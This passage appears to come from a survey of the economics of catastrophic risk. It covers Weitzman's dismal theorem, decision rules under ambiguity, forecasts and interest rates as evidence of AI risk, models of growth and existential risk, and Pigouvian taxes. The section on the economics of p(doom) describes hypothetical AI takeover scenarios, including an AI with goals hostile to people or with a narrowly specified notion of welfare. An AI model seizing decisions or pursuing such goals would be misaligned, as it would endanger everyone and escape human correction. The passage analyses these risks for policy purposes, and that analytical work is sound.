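Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, could calculate a budget because he assigned each catastrophe a probability and a finite loss. But we cannot learn either number from experience. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under assumptions economists routinely use, this ignorance can make the expected loss infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. He used warming as his example, but the theorem applies to any danger with few observations and no known limit on the damage.

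### How limited data produce a fat tail

Let consumption today be 1 and future consumption be C. The change in consumption is measured by the logarithm Y = ln C. If Y is 0, consumption has not changed. If Y is −0.7, it has halved, and if Y is −2.3, it has fallen to a tenth.

Suppose Y follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the analyst knows its spread, s. The probability of an outcome then falls very quickly as the outcome becomes more extreme. In practice, the analyst has to estimate s from a limited number of observations, n. A record without extreme outcomes is evidence that s is small, but s could still be large, because a distribution with a large spread can also produce such a record by luck.

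The analyst therefore averages over all possible bell curves, giving more weight to those that fit the data and prior beliefs. Weitzman writes those beliefs as s^(−k), where a higher k means stronger prior knowledge that the spread is small. The average is a Student's t-distribution, whose density far from the centre shrinks only in proportion to 1/|Y|^(n+k). This distribution is fat-tailed, meaning that outcomes become less likely more slowly as they grow more extreme than they would under a bell curve, because the widest curves in the average contribute nearly all the extreme outcomes. More data thin the tail, but no finite amount makes it as thin as that of a bell curve with a known spread.

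The theorem also needs a utility function. Weitzman uses the standard one, with constant relative risk aversion, in which an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), or e^(−ηY), and η is the coefficient of risk aversion. When η is 2, that value quadruples each time consumption halves, and it has no upper limit. The amount people would give up today for one certain extra unit in the future is then

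E[M] = β · E[e^(−ηY)]

where β marks down future utility. If the analyst knows the spread, this equals β · exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), where μ is the average of Y, and it is finite. If the analyst has to estimate the spread, it is infinite.

Two terrible outcomes, Y = −10 and Y = −20, show why. With η at 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth about 485 million times as much in the second outcome. On a bell curve with an average of 0 and a spread of 1, the second outcome is about 10^65 times less likely, so it adds almost nothing to the expected value. On a t-distribution with n + k = 10, the second outcome is only about 1,000 times less likely, so it adds far more than the first, and worse outcomes add even more.

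### The cap on the worst case

At Y = −20, people would be consuming one 485-millionth of what they consume today. They would have died long before consumption fell that far, so Weitzman sets a floor, D, below which people die and utility is zero. The floor depends on λ, the rate at which people trade consumption against the risk of death. Weitzman puts λ at roughly 100 times annual consumption for a single human life, comparable to Jones's 180. For the loss of civilisation or of life on Earth, λ is presumably much higher, but nobody knows by how much.

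With risk aversion of 2, the floor is D = 1/(1 + λ) and utility above it is 1 + λ − 1/C, which equals λ at today's consumption. Suppose society would give up at most a share w of its consumption to remove a probability q of falling to the floor. Then

1 + λ − 1/(1 − w) = (1 − q) · λ, so w = qλ / (1 + qλ)

| λ | Lowest possible consumption, % of today's | Most society would pay to remove a 1 in 200 risk | Most it would pay to remove a 1 in 20,000 risk |
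|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 33% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 83% | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 98% | 33% |

The 83 percent is Weitzman's own example. Within each column, the odds are the same and only the assumed severity of the worst case differs. The problem is greater when the analyst also has to estimate the odds, because a lower floor on consumption brings more of the fat tail into the calculation. In that case, the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ rises.

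Jones avoids the infinity by treating extinction as the loss of a finite number of years of life. That number is also a cap, and adding a single future generation raised it enough to nearly double the best budget in his model.

### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's reply

William Nordhaus, whose DICE model is among the most widely used in climate economics, soon responded with *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), which concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), describes an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, society should pay even if the chance of an impact is 10^(−1,000,000). Nordhaus considers this absurd, since real societies tolerate a tiny chance of ruin when removing it would be very expensive.

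With Weitzman's floor, nobody in the example would have to spend $10 trillion to remove a 1 in 10 billion risk. If λ is 1,000, removing that risk is worth one ten-millionth of consumption, or $10 million in a world that consumes $100 trillion a year. But the floor doesn't settle how much to spend against a 1 in 200 risk, because plausible values of λ give anything from a third of consumption to nearly all of it.

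Nordhaus also argues that the theorem's conclusion holds only if the tail is very fat relative to risk aversion. In a simplified version of the theorem, losses follow a Pareto distribution, a standard fat-tailed form in which a lower parameter means a fatter tail. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only if risk aversion exceeds one plus that parameter. Nordhaus estimates the parameter at about 4.2, using falls in output across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Even if it were 3, risk aversion would have to exceed 4, which he thinks is higher than people normally show.

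These data are less reassuring than they look. For falls of more than 70 percent, the estimate drops to about 2.4, which would lower the threshold to 3.4, within the range of 2 to 5 that Martin and Pindyck consider usual. The most extreme observations also all come from Liberia, which could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid when it collapsed. There would be no such help after a global catastrophe.

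In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), a reply to the first version, Weitzman agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount. But if analysts remove the infinity by truncating the tail or changing the utility function, the answer depends on where they make the cut. Nordhaus had warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would dissolve in "a sea of anxiety" about endless remote disasters. Weitzman answered that only half a dozen or so dangers were serious candidates, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems, and that each deserved its own rough estimate. Weitzman worried less about asteroids than about warming because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past collisions.

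Weitzman then imagines a policymaker who gives equal credence to two experts, one with a fat-tailed forecast and one with a thin-tailed forecast. The policymaker should lean towards the fat-tailed forecast, just as a homeowner whose advisers disagree about fire insurance should buy it. This is reasonable when both experts deserve equal credence. Applied without that condition, it would give the most influence to whoever described the largest loss, so the policymaker must still judge which forecast is plausible.

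### Which criticisms succeed

In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) divides the criticisms into those that challenge the theorem's relevance to policy, those that challenge its fat tail and those that challenge its utility function, and finds that only the last group succeeds.

Critics of its relevance point out that even if the first unit transferred to the future has infinite value, society shouldn't necessarily transfer everything, because further units have a finite value once people in the future are sure of having something. Millner replies that no policy can guarantee them anything, because cutting emissions changes the odds of the worst outcomes but may not eliminate them. Suppose damage rises with the square of temperature, and the probability density of extreme warming falls as the inverse square of warming, however much society cuts emissions.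 Expected welfare is then infinitely bad under every policy if risk aversion is above 1.5.

The fat tail is open to doubt, because other ways of representing ignorance lead to thin tails and the slow response of the oceans may limit how much the planet can warm by any given date. Millner accepts both objections but thinks they miss the larger point that consumption would reach zero at some finite temperature. Standard climate models imply that people would still be consuming something even if the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. If there is any chance of zero consumption, and risk aversion is 1 or more, the expected loss is again infinite.

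The utility function is easier to give up, because economists assume constant relative risk aversion for convenience and nobody has tested it near zero consumption. Millner replaces it with a function in which relative risk aversion falls to zero as consumption does, so even the worst outcome has finite utility. Expected losses are then finite, and events that are improbable enough no longer affect the ranking of policies.

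This solves the mathematical problem, but somebody still has to choose how bad the worst outcome is. In one of Millner's examples, raising a single parameter from 0.001 to 1 changes the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million. Asking people what they would pay may not settle the choice either, because even if everyone regards catastrophe as finitely bad, a few extremely risk-averse people can make the total for society infinite.

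### Rules that do without a single probability

Nordhaus and Weitzman both worked with expected utility, which requires one probability for each outcome. The usual justification is a 1954 proof by the statistician Leonard Savage that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency rules acts as if they had such probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg showed that many people break those rules. They would rather bet on a fair coin than on one with an unknown bias, even when they have no reason to think either side is more likely. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Some regard it as a mistake. Heal and Millner (2014) argue in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics* that reasonable people can disagree about that, and review several alternatives to expected utility.

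Neither maximin nor minimax regret uses probabilities. Under maximin, a government chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, it chooses the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between an outcome and the best the government could have achieved in the same circumstances.

Suppose a government must decide how tightly to restrict a new technology without knowing whether it is dangerous. The figures are invented and represent gains and losses in welfare.

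| Policy | If harmless | If dangerous | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0 | −60 | −60 | 20 |
| Partial limits | −15 | −50 | −50 | 15 |
| Full ban | −40 | −40 | −40 | 40 |

Maximin selects the full ban, because its worst-case loss is 40 and every other policy's is higher. Minimax regret selects partial limits, because they are never more than 15 worse than the best available policy, whereas a ban would be 40 worse if the technology turned out to be harmless.

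The disagreement disappears when the possible loss is large enough. If the dangerous technology caused a loss of 1,000 without limits and 900 with partial limits, both rules would select the ban, however unlikely the danger was. Under either rule, society would therefore also spend the $10 trillion to deflect Nordhaus's asteroid. Another weakness of maximin is that it cannot choose between policies that all leave some chance of extinction, because their worst outcomes are the same.

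Other rules use a range of probabilities. Maxmin expected utility ranks policies by their expected utility under the least favourable probabilities consistent with the evidence. Suppose the evidence is consistent with any risk of extinction from AI between 0 and 2 percent. Averaging over the range gives 1 percent, at which optimal spending in Jones's model is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Maxmin expected utility uses 2 percent, which raises optimal spending to 23.2 percent.

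The smooth ambiguity model is less extreme. It weights each set of probabilities by plausibility and penalises policies whose results vary widely across the sets. Heal and Millner report that, in simulations with DICE, ambiguity aversion raised the benefits of cutting emissions, in some cases dramatically. But it also counts against a safeguard when experts disagree about whether the safeguard would help or do harm, as they do about some proposals on nuclear weapons.

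### Estimating the odds without a record

Even a range of probabilities needs to be based on evidence, and the absence of a past catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk is low. The world has gone about 80 years without a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of that would be 92 percent if the annual risk were 0.1 percent, and still 45 percent if it were 1 percent. Yet over a century, those annual risks imply a 10 percent and a 63 percent chance of war, respectively. For extinction, the absence of a past catastrophe is even weaker evidence, because nobody would be alive to observe a record that included one.

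Near misses provide more information. If ten crises in 80 years each had a 1 in 20 chance of becoming a full-scale war, the average hazard rate was about 0.6 percent a year. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, it was about 0.01 percent. Historians can count the crises, but they have to judge how likely each was to escalate. The same incident may be evidence that the system was fragile or that its safeguards worked.

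Surveys collect such judgements from specialists. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. People who worry about the subject may have been more likely to reply. In another survey the paper cites, the median AI researcher expected human-level AI before 2050 and the median economist after 2070, and the answers changed with the wording of the question. Some experts may not have a single probability to report. Heal and Millner mention climate scientists whose views on climate sensitivity fit no consistent set of probabilities.

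Forecasting tournaments add debate and rewards for accuracy. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting short-term events. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent and the median superforecaster at 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 percent and about 0.4 percent. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

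In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6 percent. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. But across all the questions that had come due, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who feared extinction were no more or less accurate than people who did not. The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts who regularly answer new questions, which should build a longer record. Accurate forecasts of next year's technology are still only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

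### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy with a scoring rule. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If humanity survives, a forecast of a 10 percent chance of extinction receives a penalty of 0.01, and a forecast of zero receives none. If humanity dies out, nobody is left to score either forecast. A forecaster who cares only about the score therefore does best by forecasting zero. Ordinary bets have the same problem, because a person who correctly bets on extinction can't collect.

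One solution is to pay that person first. In 2017 Bryan Caplan gave the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity survived to 2030. Yudkowsky was in effect borrowing at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. Someone who could borrow more cheaply elsewhere would do better with an ordinary loan over the same period, however likely they thought extinction was, because they would also have to repay that loan only if humanity survived. Agreeing to such a bet is therefore weak evidence of how likely a person thinks extinction is. The bet also depends on the borrower being willing and able to repay many years later.

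The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group. If each group expects the other to look for the truth, its best strategy is to do the same. The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Both methods can encourage honesty and effort, but neither can detect an error that everyone shares.

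### What interest rates can reveal

A long-term loan resembles Caplan's bet, because the lender gives up money now for a repayment that is useful only if the lender is alive to spend it. Chow and colleagues argue that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, should therefore reveal whether investors expect AI to transform or destroy the world. In the simplest model,

r = ρ + δ + η · g

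where ρ is the discount rate, δ the yearly chance of extinction and g the growth rate of consumption. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Lenders then demand a higher return in either case. If AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, the threshold that Chow and colleagues use, real rates would exceed 30 percent even with risk aversion of only 1.

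To test the link with growth, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia with later growth. They also used inflation forecasts to build a larger set of real rates for 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher long-term rates. In an earlier forum post, they had argued that because real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited real rates of 1.2 percent over one year and 1.6 percent over thirty as evidence that such AI was far off. The one-year rate is poor evidence for this because it reflects expectations for only the next year.

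In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how US Treasury yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In the paper's model, this means that a typical release lowered investors' expectations of growth, the probability they assigned to an extreme outcome, or both. The sample has only 15 events, and other news may have affected yields around some of them. For example, GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when investors were buying Treasury bonds for safety.

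Interest rates also can't show whether investors have extinction or the end of material scarcity in mind. Andrews and Farboodi point out that these outcomes, "doom" and "bliss", affect bond prices in the same way because savings stop mattering in both. Greater uncertainty about growth can lower rates, because people save more in case things go badly, but Andrews and Farboodi do not think this explains their results.

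Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on interest rates could depend on the form the growth takes. If people expected AI to produce expensive new treatments that add decades to life, they might save more to afford them, and rates could fall.

The payout problem also leaves traders with only a weak incentive to correct a market that ignores extinction. A trader who expects extinction in 2040 can profit by selling long-term bonds only if other investors come to share that fear and push prices down while there is still time to spend the money.

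Even if markets were perfectly informed, most of the risks that governments need to consider would barely change interest rates. If Ord's 1 in 10 chance of an AI catastrophe were spread evenly over the century and every such catastrophe meant extinction, it would add only about 0.1 percentage points to rates. That is less than the average movement Andrews and Farboodi found around a single AI release. Low rates are therefore some evidence against an imminent explosion in growth or a very high chance of extinction, but they cannot show whether the risk over the century is 10 percent or zero.

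## Whether economic growth raises or lowers the danger

A government has to decide how fast to let AI develop even if it cannot tell whether the risk is 10 percent or zero. Faster growth makes people richer and may bring dangerous inventions sooner, but it may also bring the means of dealing with existing dangers. Economists usually study this choice by modelling a single planner who decides for the whole world and cares about both consumption and survival. Leaving out rivalry between companies and between states makes the models much easier to solve, but it also omits a large part of the problem.

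### Jones's gamble

In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), first released as a working paper in 2023, Jones asks how large a chance of extinction the planner should accept in exchange for faster growth. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year for ever. With AI it grows by 10 percent, but there is a one-time probability δ that everyone dies as soon as the planner adopts the technology. If U₀ is the value of the future without AI, and U₁ its value with AI if humanity survives, the planner should adopt AI when (1 − δ) · U₁ is greater than U₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

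δ* = 1 − U₀ / U₁

Suppose risk aversion is 2 and today's consumption is 1. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, which makes yearly utility 7 − 1/c, with death counting as zero. He discounts future utility by 2 percent a year, half for impatience (net of births) and half because 1 percent of people die each year. The constant 7 therefore adds up to 7/0.02 = 350. If consumption grows 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it, the term 1/c reduces this total by 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 without AI and by 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 with it. Total utility is then U₀ = 325 without AI and U₁ = 341.7 with it, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − U₀/U₁ = 4.9 percent.

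| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The acceptable risk falls sharply because utility has a ceiling when risk aversion is above 1. With risk aversion of 2, nobody's yearly utility can exceed 7, and Americans already have 6, so the planner would accept at most a 7.1 percent risk of extinction even for infinite consumption. With risk aversion of 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and considers it a reason to prefer higher values of risk aversion.

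How much risk people would accept also depends on how rich they are. With risk aversion of 2, people who consume half as much as the average American would accept a risk of up to 10 percent on the same assumptions, because extra consumption is worth more to them. A decision that suits rich countries may therefore not suit poor ones, even if both face the same danger.

In a simpler version of the model, the planner can run AI for a while and then switch it off. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. With risk aversion of 1, the planner runs AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55, and accepts a 1 in 3 chance of ending humanity. With risk aversion of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a 57 percent gain in consumption and a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the planner never starts.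 This version assumes no growth once AI is off. Tom Houlden's *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* adds ordinary growth of 2 percent, which in one case shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15.

### Longer lives and the option of waiting

The acceptable risk rises again if AI also lengthens lives. Extra consumption adds little once utility nears its ceiling, but extra years of life have no such limit, and they are what people would lose to extinction. If AI halved mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, life expectancy would double to 200 years and the constant 7 a year would be worth 467 instead of 350. With risk aversion of 2, this would justify a 26 percent risk even if AI did not raise growth.

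Part of the gain comes from a larger population, since Jones keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. In another example, where the number of births is constant, lives double in length and the planner does not discount the future, the acceptable risk is 50 percent. Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate to almost zero, the acceptable risk from an AI that delivers infinite consumption falls to about 3 percent if lives stay the same length, but rises to 91 percent if mortality halves.

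These high figures assume that if a society refuses AI today, its death rate will never fall. But it might develop better medicine without AI, or adopt AI later when it is safer. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further. With the numbers above and risk aversion of 2, waiting a year loses only about 0.2 percent of the value of the future. If the risk today is 2 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to 1.8 percent. If AI would also halve mortality, the risk has to fall to about 1.4 percent, because people whom AI would have saved die during the delay.

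In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for warning about AI, also weighs the interests of people now alive. Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead* that Bostrom mostly favours moving fast, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In Jones's model, at least, the case for haste depends on how much a delay would improve safety, which the model does not estimate.

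### Standing still when danger already exists

Jones assumes that the world without AI is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) drop this assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They argue that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Up to that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety, so society does not have to choose between them.

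The argument is easiest to follow in their version of December 2024. It begins with what they call state risk, which depends on the technologies that exist at a given time rather than on the invention of new ones. The danger from existing nuclear arsenals is an example. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard rate at that level and Ȧ the speed at which technology advances. Adding up the hazard over all future levels gives the cumulative risk

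X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

and the chance that humanity never suffers a catastrophe of its own making is e^(−X). Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves X.

Suppose the hazard rate stays at 0.1 percent a year until technology advances far enough to eliminate it, which takes a century at the present pace. The chance of surviving until then is about 90 percent. At twice the pace, it takes 50 years and the chance is 95 percent. If technology stopped advancing, the hazard would never end. The chance of surviving a thousand years would be 37 percent, and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

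Jones's answer changes considerably if AI would also reduce other extinction risks. Suppose the world already faces an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year from other sources, and a successful AI would remove it. With risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable risk from AI then rises from 4.9 to 9.6 percent. If AI left the other risks as they are, this limit would hardly change. Existing risks are therefore a good reason to accept the risk from AI only if AI would help reduce them.

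If no future technology ever makes the world safe, X is infinite however fast the economy grows, and catastrophe is certain. Faster growth can't lower the chance of permanent survival, which is already zero, but it can bring the catastrophe forward. That matters a great deal to the people who would otherwise have lived in the meantime.

### The rise and fall of risk

The first part of the argument gives no reason to expect a safer future. The second part tries to supply one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the planner give up some consumption for safety, by banning dangerous products or by paying for things like pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

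δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

Here A is the most that people could consume with the available technology, x is the share of A they actually consume, and δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. A higher α means danger grows faster with technology, and a higher β means restraint reduces danger more.

While people are poor, they value extra consumption more than a slightly lower hazard, so the planner gives up no consumption for safety (x = 1) and the hazard rises with technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have a more valuable future to lose. At some point the planner starts to give up consumption for safety by reducing x, and the hazard begins to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this inverted-U path an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for inequality and pollution. In this model, faster growth helps because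 society spends less time at each dangerous level and becomes willing to give up consumption for safety sooner.

Their simulation starts in 1949 and uses risk aversion of 1.5, with growth and discounting both at 2 percent a year. In the simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and begins to fall around the middle of this century. The chance of surviving permanently, as of today, is about 65 percent. Gaining ten years of progress at once would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

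Safety in this model also requires people to give up a growing share of their potential consumption. In the long run, potential consumption grows by 2 percent a year but actual consumption grows by only 0.8 percent, so the share people enjoy shrinks towards zero. Even so, the hazard rate falls by only 0.4 percent a year and takes more than 170 years to halve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that the model does not support opposing strict regulation of AI, because growth lowers risk largely by making strict regulation come sooner.

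### When faster growth makes survival less likely

This result requires risk aversion above 1. Otherwise the planner never cuts the hazard quickly enough, and catastrophe is certain in the end. It also requires β to exceed α, which means that society can lower the hazard by keeping consumption constant and putting all the gains from growth into safety. Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft, which used a different model, similarly found that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger rises steeply with the size of the economy and research runs quickly into diminishing returns.

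Progress also has to speed up evenly across safeguards and dangerous technology. Suppose that safeguards improve at a fixed pace and divide the hazard by (1 + t)² after t years, while dangerous technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^k. If k is below 1, the total hazard over all time is finite and humanity may survive. If faster growth raises k above 1 without speeding up the safeguards, the total becomes infinite and survival is impossible. This could describe a world in which AI improves faster than the laws and institutions meant to control it.

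Another problem is transition risk, the danger that comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. AI poses this kind of risk in Jones's model, where the danger arrives with adoption and then passes. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, running the experiments faster doesn't change the total risk, but stopping before the most dangerous ones lowers it. If haste makes each experiment riskier, slowing down also lowers the total. Suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed then halves the development time and multiplies the total hazard by 2^(ζ−1), so the total doubles if ζ is 2.

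A good planner would respond to faster development with more caution. With the simulation's values, a brief acceleration then lowers transition risk for any ζ below 5, but only after the planner has begun to give up consumption for safety, which happens some decades from now in the simulation. Until then, acceleration lowers the risk only if ζ is below 1. The higher limit also relies on safeguards that cover many experiments at once, such as wastewater monitoring for pathogens, rather than those each laboratory needs for itself, such as protective equipment.

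When both kinds of risk are present, the safest growth rate may have an upper limit but is always above zero, according to a passage of the December 2025 paper quoted in *Strategy* (2026) by the business newsletter 2PM. This rules out a permanent halt as the safest choice, but if AI is advancing faster than the safest rate, slowing it down would reduce the risk. The result therefore does not establish 2PM's broader conclusion that slowing technological progress usually makes collapse more likely.

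### Abundance, takeover and doom

Jones's planner faces all of the risk from AI at the moment of adoption. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow it to arrive later. They consider "transformative" AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, and divide the probability of doom into four parts:

p(doom) = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ + p₁ · p₂ · (1 − p₃) · p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that such AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the important decisions, p₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare, and p₄ the chance that goals that were right at first go wrong later and cannot be corrected. Growiec and Prettner have no measurements of these probabilities and use illustrative values. If all four are 50 percent, the probability of doom is 19 percent and the probability of a good takeover is 6 percent. If such AI is certain to arrive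 and has an 80 percent chance of taking over and a 10 percent chance of each kind of failure, the probability of doom is 15 percent and the probability of a good takeover is 65 percent. People who give similar figures for doom can therefore expect very different futures.

They describe five ways a takeover could fail. The AI might not value people at all. It might pursue too narrow a version of human welfare, leaving out something essential such as fresh water, or too broad a version that includes something deadly. It might also overlook the increasing side effects of rapid growth, or stop working after people had come to depend on it. Some of these failures would kill everyone at once, while others might take decades.

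The welfare comparison assumes that growth stays at 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover. With one, growth could approach the rate at which computing hardware accumulates, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. The comparison covers risk aversion between 0.7 and 2 and discount rates between 0.2 and 5 percent. The planner would pay a great deal to remove even a small risk of doom and, if the risk cannot be removed, may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. As in Jones's model, the planner may accept the risk if utility has no upper limit, but would still pay a lot to reduce it.

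Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They calculate how much safety is worth but, like Jones in his work on spending, not how much of it money can buy. They also assume that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would hold back an automated economy. If people could stay in charge and still have fairly fast growth, they would give up little by refusing a takeover. In Jones's example with risk aversion of 2, growth of 10 percent provides two thirds of the benefit of infinite consumption.

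### Conflict and the limits of a single planner

Carl Shulman objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft assumes away nearly all of the problem by modeling a planner who acts for all of humanity. Such a planner would spend nothing on fighting nuclear wars, so there would be no nuclear arsenals. The planner also would not have neglected protective equipment after SARS or let companies race to build dangerous AI. In Shulman's view, safety efforts are weak because of conflict and externalities, and higher incomes will not remove either. A country that fears conquest will accept a risk of global catastrophe to avoid it, however rich its people are.

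One reply is that neglect of future generations matters more than rivalry between countries. The United States might value safety about ten times as highly if it cared about foreigners as much as about Americans, but it could value safety far more than that if it cared equally about all future Americans. Shulman answers that concern for the distant future can also make conflict worse, because it raises the value of controlling that future. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists argued for a preventive war on the grounds that totalitarianism might otherwise last.

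The models can account for part of this objection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result holds for any positive discount rate, so their planner can be quite short-sighted. Free riding would delay the response to danger but not prevent it. A rough calculation suggests that if the world in their simulation consisted of 25 equal countries, each counting only its own 4 percent of the benefit from safety, they would start to restrain dangerous technology about a century later than a single planner would. By then the hazard would be more than 1 percent a year, and humanity would have had only about an even chance of surviving the delay.

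Conflict is harder to include in the model, which assumes that people accept danger because they want to consume more, and that this desire weakens as they grow richer. States build weapons because they fear one another, and growth gives them more money to do so. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting failure of policy could overturn their result. The large nuclear arsenals of rich countries suggest that such failures are common, so the paper's argument is weakest for nuclear war and for AI developed in an arms race.

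### Defensive technologies first

A government can try to speed up defensive technologies and delay dangerous ones, a policy known as differential technological development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more for safety than changing the overall pace of research.

Changing the pace of research lowers the risk if it shortens the time when people have a dangerous technology but no defence against it. Suppose a new weapon will arrive in 10 years and a defence against it in 20, and each year in between carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The risk over the gap is 9.6 percent. Getting the defence five years sooner, or the weapon five years later, reduces it to 4.9 percent. Doubling the speed of all research would also halve the gap, while halving the speed would double it.

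For this to work, governments must be able to advance one technology without advancing the other. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted this was possible, because inventions are hard to separate from the underlying science. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that a lasting separation may not be necessary. If transformative AI could arrive soon, a lead of several years for defensive technology might be very valuable, and von Neumann seems to have thought a delay of that length was feasible.

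Governments also have to know in advance which technologies are defensive. Clean energy is easy to classify, because cheaper solar power reduces emissions and creates no comparable danger. Pathogen research is harder, since the same experiment may help design both a vaccine and a weapon. Work that makes AI follow instructions more reliably could prevent a loss of control, but it could also make AI more profitable and speed up its development, or give a dictator a more obedient security service.

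The defence must then be good enough, and enough people must use it. A vaccine that takes a year to produce is little help against a disease that spreads in weeks, and a method for controlling AI protects nobody if the most reckless developer ignores it. Holding back the dangerous technology is harder still, because a delay in one country achieves little if another goes ahead. A government can fund defensive research on its own, but it usually needs other countries to cooperate in slowing the dangerous technology.

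## Taxes and quantity limits on dangerous activities

Companies and households make many of the choices that put others at risk. A government can influence these choices by taxing or limiting the dangerous activity. The British economist Arthur Pigou proposed such taxes in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), and economists now use the name Pigouvian tax for a tax equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others.

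### How the tax works

Let q be the amount of a harmful activity, B(q) the firm's profit from it and D(q) the harm to everyone else. Without a tax, the firm expands until one more unit adds nothing to its profit, so B′(q) = 0. Society does best at the level q* that maximises B(q) − D(q), where B′(q*) = D′(q*). If the government charges a tax of t per unit, the firm maximises B(q) − tq and stops where B′(q) = t. Setting t equal to D′(q*) therefore leads the firm to choose q*.

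Suppose a power station emits q thousand tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. One more tonne lets it earn another 100 − q dollars, and every tonne does $40 of harm to others.

| | No tax | Tax of $40 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions, tonnes | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Profit before tax | $5.0 million | $4.2 million |
| Harm to others | $4.0 million | $2.4 million |
| Net benefit to society | $1.0 million | $1.8 million |

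The station also pays $2.4 million in tax, but society does not lose that money, because the government can spend it or use it to cut other taxes. If many stations pay the same tax, each cuts emissions until the next tonne would cost $40 to avoid, so the total reduction costs as little as possible. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?*, cite a regular poll of about 40 prominent economists in which almost all agree that a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than other policies.

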